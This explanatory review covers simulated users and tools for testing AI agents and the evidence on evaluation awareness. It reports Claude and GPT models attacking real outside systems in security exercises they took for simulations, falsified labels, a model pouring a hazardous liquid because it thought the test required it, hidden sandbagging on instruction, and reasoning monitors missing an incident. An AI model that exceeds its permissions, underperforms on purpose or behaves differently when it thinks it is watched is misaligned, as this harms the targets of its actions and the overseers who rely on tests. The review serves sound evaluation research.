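*MultiVerse* instead limits what the simulated user can do. The user has a short list of facts and reveals them mainly in answer to direct questions. Reviewers found that it followed its rules in 97 of 100 conversations. By comparison, Barres and colleagues found errors in 40% to 47% of conversations with the simulator they inherited from τ-bench, and in 16% in their own telephone-support tasks. Having a simulated user that follows its rules reduces the number of runs that fail because the user gave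 wrong information, though it doesn't mean that the user behaves like a person. Limiting what the user volunteers also tests whether the agent asks for missing information, which a talkative simulator would hide. In 29.5% of attempts at tasks with missing information, the agent never asked the user for it.

### What users thought of passes and failures

The 451 participants also rated the agent after each conversation, and GPT-5.1 rated the same conversations. On average, GPT-5.1 rated how human the agent seemed higher than participants did by 55% of the scale, and overall performance higher by 18% of the scale. It rated task completion slightly lower than they did. A developer who relied on GPT-5.1's ratings would therefore overestimate how much customers enjoyed using the agent.

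τ-bench's verdicts didn't follow people's opinions either. Participants judged 70.6% of the failed runs to be successful, and 33% of the passed runs to be unsuccessful or only partly successful. Their ratings for efficiency, smoothness and willingness to use the agent again were almost the same whether the run had passed or failed.

These percentages show that a correct database and a satisfied customer are different outcomes, so a shop that cares about both has to measure each separately. The percentages aren't error rates for the grader, because a customer can't see the database and may be satisfied with an agent that falsely claims to have cancelled her order. Some of τ-bench's tasks are also faulty.

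### Cost, coverage and sources of error

| Simulator | Cost | Coverage | Main sources of error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-written tools | A lot of programming, then very little per call | Only the rules someone has programmed | Bugs, missing rules and misleading descriptions |
| Code based on recordings | Test accounts and recorded calls, then very little per call | Whatever the recordings brought out | Situations that nobody recorded |
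| Language model as a tool | Little preparation, but at least one model call for each tool call | Almost any tool with a text description | Missed side effects, invented rules and forgotten state |
| Language model as a user | Little preparation, but a model call for each message | Any request someone can describe | Too much help for the agent and too little variety |

Gecko simulated all 8,578 tools in BFCL from their descriptions, about ten times as many as programmers wrote for *MultiVerse*. Gecko also isn't very expensive. With GPT-4o and up to three retries, a simple task cost about 2.6 cents, compared with 1 cent for a single attempt.

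For a state check, simulating tools in code is safer than having a model play them, even if a model wrote the code. A bug in code has the same effect every time, so someone can find it, fix it and replay the old runs. A model playing a tool may invent a rule in one run and not in the next. Models are more useful for trying out many unfamiliar tools and for playing users, whose behaviour nobody can write down as a set of rules.

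### Whether verdicts match the real system's

Most of these studies test a part of the simulator, such as its responses, state changes or conversational style. Researchers seldom measure whether a run that passes in the simulator would also pass in the real system, which is what testers usually want to know.

Zhang and colleagues tested Gecko using GPT-4o's solutions to BFCL tasks, which they labelled as successes or failures with BFCL's own grader. A model judge then assessed each solution twice, once with results from BFCL's tools and once with results from Gecko's. The judge recognised 96.7% of the successes with BFCL's tools and 91.3% with Gecko's. It recognised 87.5% of the failures in both cases, though not necessarily the same ones. BFCL's tools, which Zhang and colleagues call "real", are hand-written simulators, so the test compares one simulator with another. *MIRAGE* compared outcomes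 with those from real services, but in only eight tests.

The study with 451 people measured how real users affected pass rates, but the shop and the airline were still simulated. A fuller study would also use real services, with test accounts so that agents could send messages and delete files safely.

1. The researchers put the same records in the real account and the simulator.
2. Several agents attempt each task many times in both, and the same state check grades every run.
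3. The researchers replay the calls from each simulated run in a fresh copy of the real account, and note the first result or state change that differs.
4. Real people play the user in a sample of the tasks, including easy and hard ones.

An agent can pass a task on one run and fail it on the next, even in the same system. If it passes 70% of the time, two separate runs in the real system will give the same verdict only 58% of the time (0.7² + 0.3²). A run in a perfect simulator would match a real run no more often than that. Researchers should therefore compare each task's pass rate in the two systems, not the verdicts of individual pairs of runs.

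Replaying an agent's calls in the real system keeps its choices fixed, so the verdicts can be compared directly. The replay shows how the real system would have handled those calls, but not what the agent would have done after seeing a different result. If the verdicts agree about 95% of the time, estimating that rate to within 3 percentage points takes about 200 independent runs. Destructive calls need more runs, because being 95% confident that fewer than 1% of their simulated passes are wrong requires about 300 such passes with no failures in the real account.

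## Agents that suspect, or are told, that the target is simulated

Even if a simulated shop returns the same results and stores the same changes as the real one, its scores can be misleading if the agent behaves differently because it believes the shop is simulated. The agent might follow policy more carefully because it thinks someone is testing it, or cancel orders more freely because it thinks no real customer is waiting for a parcel. In both cases, the state check correctly records what happened in the simulator, but the score is a poor predictor of how the agent would behave in the real shop.

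Let u be the share of test runs in which the agent suspects a simulation, and u′ the share of real runs in which it does. Let b₁ be the rate of some behaviour when the agent is suspicious, and b₀ the rate when it isn't. If the tasks are otherwise alike and suspicion causes the difference in behaviour, then

rate in the test − rate in real use = (u − u′)(b₁ − b₀).

Suppose an agent cancels an order against the shop's policy in 4% of runs when it suspects the shop is simulated and 20% when it doesn't. If it is suspicious in 30% of test runs and 1% of real ones, it breaks the policy in 15.2% of test runs but 19.8% of real ones. If the agent acted the same way whether or not it was suspicious, even frequent suspicion wouldn't bias the test's estimate of the real rate.

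### How researchers detect suspicion

Researchers call a model's recognition that it is being tested "evaluation awareness". OpenAI also uses the broader term "metagaming" for reasoning about oversight or feedback from outside the scenario, such as how a grader will score a run.

Researchers usually measure suspicion by searching the model's written reasoning for remarks about a test. This misses any suspicion that the model doesn't write down, and it works poorly when a provider releases only summaries of the reasoning. OpenAI also warns that metagaming may become harder to read as training continues.

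Researchers can also pause a run and ask the model whether its target is real, but the answer depends on how they ask. When Anthropic asked Claude Mythos 5 whether its actions might do real harm, the model acknowledged the possibility in 13% of ordinary answers and 27% of answers it was told would stay private.

Another method is to show the model two transcripts, one from a test and one from real use, and ask which is more realistic. The realism win rate is the share of pairs in which the model picks the test. It would be about 50% if the model couldn't tell the two apart. *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (Ahlqvist, Guan and colleagues, 2026) treats unprompted remarks as a lower limit on awareness and this comparison as closer to an upper limit. A model may spot a test when asked to look for one, yet never consider whether it is being tested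 while working.

Tools that read a model's internal activity could in principle detect suspicion that the model doesn't state. One such tool turns that activity into a written description. In 19% of the steps where Mythos 5 called its surroundings simulated, the description suggested that the surroundings were real. But the tool can produce false descriptions, and Anthropic treats the result as weak evidence.

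### How often models mention a test

Nolan (2025) reported in *‘I think you’re testing me’* that Claude Sonnet 4.5 often recognised that it was being tested. The table gives more recent rates, all based on written reasoning.

| Test | Model | Runs with stated suspicion |
|---|---|---|
| Hazardous robot tasks, one reply | Several | 19% |
| Hazardous robot tasks, continuous control | Several | 6% |
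| Simulated repeats of OpenAI's own coding tasks | GPT-5.6 Sol | 2.8% |
| Simulated repeats of OpenAI's own coding tasks | GPT-6 Astra | 9.6% |
| Tests for deception and sabotage | GPT-5.5 | 27.7% |
| Tests for deception and sabotage | GPT-6 Astra | 41.1% |

The robot results come from *SayDo* (2026) and the others from OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). Apollo Research ran the deception tests, where the rate rose to 50.6% at Astra's highest reasoning setting. The rates aren't comparable across the three groups because the classifiers and models differ. Even within the robot tests, most of the suspicious runs came from one model, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash.

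The rate of stated suspicion was 0.76% in the original coding tasks, which were real work. By the formula above, a difference of 8.8 points in stated suspicion can change the rate of any behaviour by at most 8.8 points. Unspoken suspicion could change it further. The original tasks also came from a mix of models, so 0.76% may not be Astra's own rate.

OpenAI published its *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) on 17 November. According to Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026), the card reports more signs of evaluation awareness in GPT-6.2 Astra than in GPT-6 Astra, and similar results for the two models on most alignment tests. Mowshowitz expects future Astra models to always be aware of tests unless OpenAI changes course. This forecast is based on a short series of models, but the increase in signs of awareness makes the similar test results less reassuring.

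### Whether suspicion changes behaviour

In *SayDo*, DeepSeek acted unsafely in 24% of the runs in which it mentioned a test and 39% of those in which it didn't. The other two open-weight models also acted unsafely less often when they mentioned a test. Suspicion may not have caused the difference, because an obvious hazard could prompt both caution and the thought that the scenario is a test. Suspicion also didn't always lead to caution. In one run, a model reasoned that refusing might be the "correct" answer, then decided that the test probably required it to pour the liquid, and poured it.

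OpenAI's coding comparison suggests that suspecting a test has a small effect. GPT-6 Astra took 53% fewer seriously misaligned actions than GPT-5.6 Sol across all tasks, and 57% fewer after the researchers excluded every task on which either model had mentioned a test, so stated suspicion doesn't explain Astra's better result. Apollo was more cautious about its own tests. Astra falsified labels in only 17 of 10,000 runs of one test, but Apollo says that low rates like this provide little evidence about Astra's alignment, because the model was highly aware of being tested and the testing period was short.

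Better evidence would come from changing only how real the environment looks. *Propensity Inference* (2026) varied features of the environment and measured how often Claude 4.5 models suspected a test. Richer background material had a modest effect on two of the models. Threats, and conflicts between the model's goals and people's, had an effect of 2:1 at most, less than the researchers expected. Suspicion is evidently hard to remove by correcting a few obvious clues.

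Ahlqvist and colleagues also measured behaviour. They used Petri, a testing tool in which one language model, the auditor, invents a scenario and plays the tools for the model being tested. Their method, critique refinement, adds several steps before each of the auditor's actions:

1. The auditor drafts four versions of the action.
2. A copy of the tested model criticises each draft, and the auditor revises it. They do this twice, keeping a revision only if the copy finds it more like real use.
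3. The copy compares the four results in a knockout, and the auditor uses the winner.

Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.5 Flash showed more worrying behaviour in the more realistic tests, while GPT-5.5 showed less. But making the tests more realistic also changed their content. Harmful requests became subtler and more gradual, and Sonnet more often went along with them. GPT-5.5 had scored badly in the original tests partly because it took drastic steps, such as emailing a regulator, when it found blatant wrongdoing, which was less common in the realistic versions. Realism can therefore change a test's result, but the experiment did not establish how much of the change came from reduced suspicion.

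### Real systems taken for simulated ones

In September 2026, Anthropic published *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, about four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. Each model was doing a security exercise and had been told it had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected it to the real internet. In a separate incident at the UK AI Security Institute, the testers had given the model internet access on purpose, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026).

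Anthropic's first report, *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (July 2026), came out before the company had found the fourth case. It attributed the attacks to the models' belief that their targets were simulated. The September assessment withdrew that explanation as too simple, because the models had read the evidence in a biased way.

Claude Mythos 5 received many signs that it was on the real internet. Anthropic showed the tool results one at a time to separate copies of the model, which judged 79% of them to come from real systems. During the incident, Mythos 5 clearly recognised such evidence in about 1% of its steps. It described the results as simulated in 72% and did not address the question in the rest. An unreleased research model did better but was also biased. While investigating whether the internet was real, it counted 31% of the evidence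 as pointing to a real internet, whereas a separate copy that saw the items one at a time counted 66%.

Anthropic then edited the records of three incidents and let each model continue from the edited point.

| Model | What it believed, by its own account | Effect of changing the signs of reality | Effect of an explicit statement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | The target was simulated | It admitted more often that the target might be real, but acted much as before | Told that the target was real, it never continued by the same route, but looked for a simulated one in 22% of replays |
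| Research model | The target was simulated, until it recognised a real company | It stopped in 5.5% of replays with the real company's name and none with an invented name | It always stopped when researchers began its reasoning with a statement that the company was real |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | The target was real but part of the exercise | It engaged with the target in 67% of replays, against 69% without the added evidence | It did so in 23% after a notice forbidding access, and none after a direct instruction |

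Opus 4.7's behavior depended more on whether it had permission than on whether the target was real. An early version of Opus 4.6, the model in the fourth incident, also never called its surroundings simulated, but it treated the systems it attacked as part of the exercise. Behavior also depended partly on momentum from earlier actions. When Anthropic reminded Mythos 5 which systems it was allowed to touch, the model stopped at once in 90% of replays. When the reminder came three turns earlier, it stopped in only 40%.

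These experiments are better evidence about causes than the models' own explanations, but they began partway through runs that had already gone wrong. Anthropic also didn't rerun the incidents from the start with the statement about having no internet access removed, so nobody knows how often the models would have behaved the same way without it.

### Tests that announce a simulation

Telling an agent that "this is a test shop and none of the orders are real" changes the task. If the agent then cancels order 19 to see how the tool works, it will fail the state check, but it may have reasoned that nobody would be affected. The result shows what the agent does when it believes it can't hurt anyone, and is much weaker evidence of what it would do with a real customer's order.

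Anthropic faced this problem when it rebuilt the Mythos 5 incident as a simulation. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in about 80% of runs, while the newer Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 did so in about 30%. The newer models acted harmfully only after correctly stating that the environment was simulated. The test can't show whether they would have stopped if the target were real or wrongly called it simulated.

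The UK AI Security Institute also doesn't yet know how far GPT-6 Astra's suspicion that it was in a simulation influenced its actions. In simulated security exercises, Astra often considered that the environment might be simulated and sometimes spotted real flaws in it. It attacked targets outside the exercise in 60 of 499 runs (12%) when the instructions didn't mention internet access, and in 2 of 500 (0.4%) when they ruled it out more explicitly. This drop shows that a tester should state the limits of a task separately from any claim about whether the target is real.

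Protecting real systems requires a network that the agent can't leave, even if its prompt labels the target as simulated. Graders also can't rely on the agent's description of its environment. When Anthropic tested new monitors that read a model's reasoning, the monitors missed the Mythos 5 incident because the model's reasoning led them to treat the environment as simulated.

### More realistic tests and their limits

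Critique refinement raised every model's realism win rate. Sonnet 4.6's went from 10% to 26% and Gemini 3.5 Flash's from 14% to 23%, while Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 rose only from 2% to 7% and from 1% to 6%. All four models could still usually pick out the test. The refined audits also drifted from the behaviour they were meant to examine, especially with GPT-5.5. When Ahlqvist and colleagues used a similar amount of computing on longer audits instead, they found more worrying behaviour, but the scenarios were less realistic. A tester looking for any failure might prefer the longer audits, while one who fears that a model is hiding its failures needs the realism.

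Another method puts the tested model in the software it would use at work, such as Claude Code, with the same instructions and tool descriptions. This raised Sonnet 4.6's win rate on coding tasks from 9% to 21%, but the other four models stayed at 3% or below. Combining it with critique refinement worked better than either method alone.

OpenAI instead started from 54,218 past coding tasks from its own staff, removed the last turn of each conversation and had the new model write it again. A language model supplied the tool results and could run code in a reconstructed copy of the files. When asked to pick the original from each pair, GPT-5.6 Sol chose the simulated version 42.6% of the time, fairly close to the 50% expected from guessing. This rate isn't comparable with Ahlqvist and colleagues' rates, because their real transcripts came from unrelated conversations, while OpenAI's pairs shared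 the same beginning.

A shop could do the same with past customer conversations, if it had permission to use them and could restore its records as they were at the time. But those conversations contain only requests customers have already made, and serious failures are rare, with OpenAI's 54,218 tasks producing 34 serious flags for Astra. The method also replays only the last turn, so it can miss problems that develop over a long run.

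A high win rate is also limited evidence. A judge that can't tell two transcripts apart may miss a clue that the next model notices, and that model may notice the clue without acting on it. Testers still need to compare behaviour, which they could do by running the forbidden cancellation task with the simulation label, without it, and with realistic records in place of names like "Test Customer 1". They should also give the agent a working way to stop. When Anthropic offered its research model a penalty-free exit, the model took it every time within four turns of losing its original target. The early Opus 4.6 had tried to give up eight times, but a fault in the test software prevented it.

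METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, saw GPT-5.6 Sol reason about its test environment. METR says it could become more worried if later models misbehave much less, because they may have learned to avoid detection. It has not shown that this has happened. It argues that tests before release can't settle the question and that evaluators need deep access to a company's internal systems.

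### Routine capability tests

The effect may be small for ordinary tests of competence. When a customer asks the shop to change an address, the right calls are the same whether the shop is real or simulated, and the agent has no obvious reason to act differently. The rates b₁ and b₀ should then be nearly equal, however often the agent suspects a test. *SayDo* found no systematic influence on outcomes even on its hazardous tasks, and Ahlqvist and colleagues say that current models rarely appear to game evaluations.

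The case for a small effect is still mostly an argument from incentives, since none of these studies compared success on routine tasks with and without suspicion. The main exception would be a model that does badly on purpose. OpenAI found that, when researchers told it to, GPT-6 Astra could do this without its monitors detecting it. This shows that the model can hide its ability, but not that it does so unprompted. The case is also weaker for destructive calls, because an agent that believes an order is real has a reason to check again before cancelling it.
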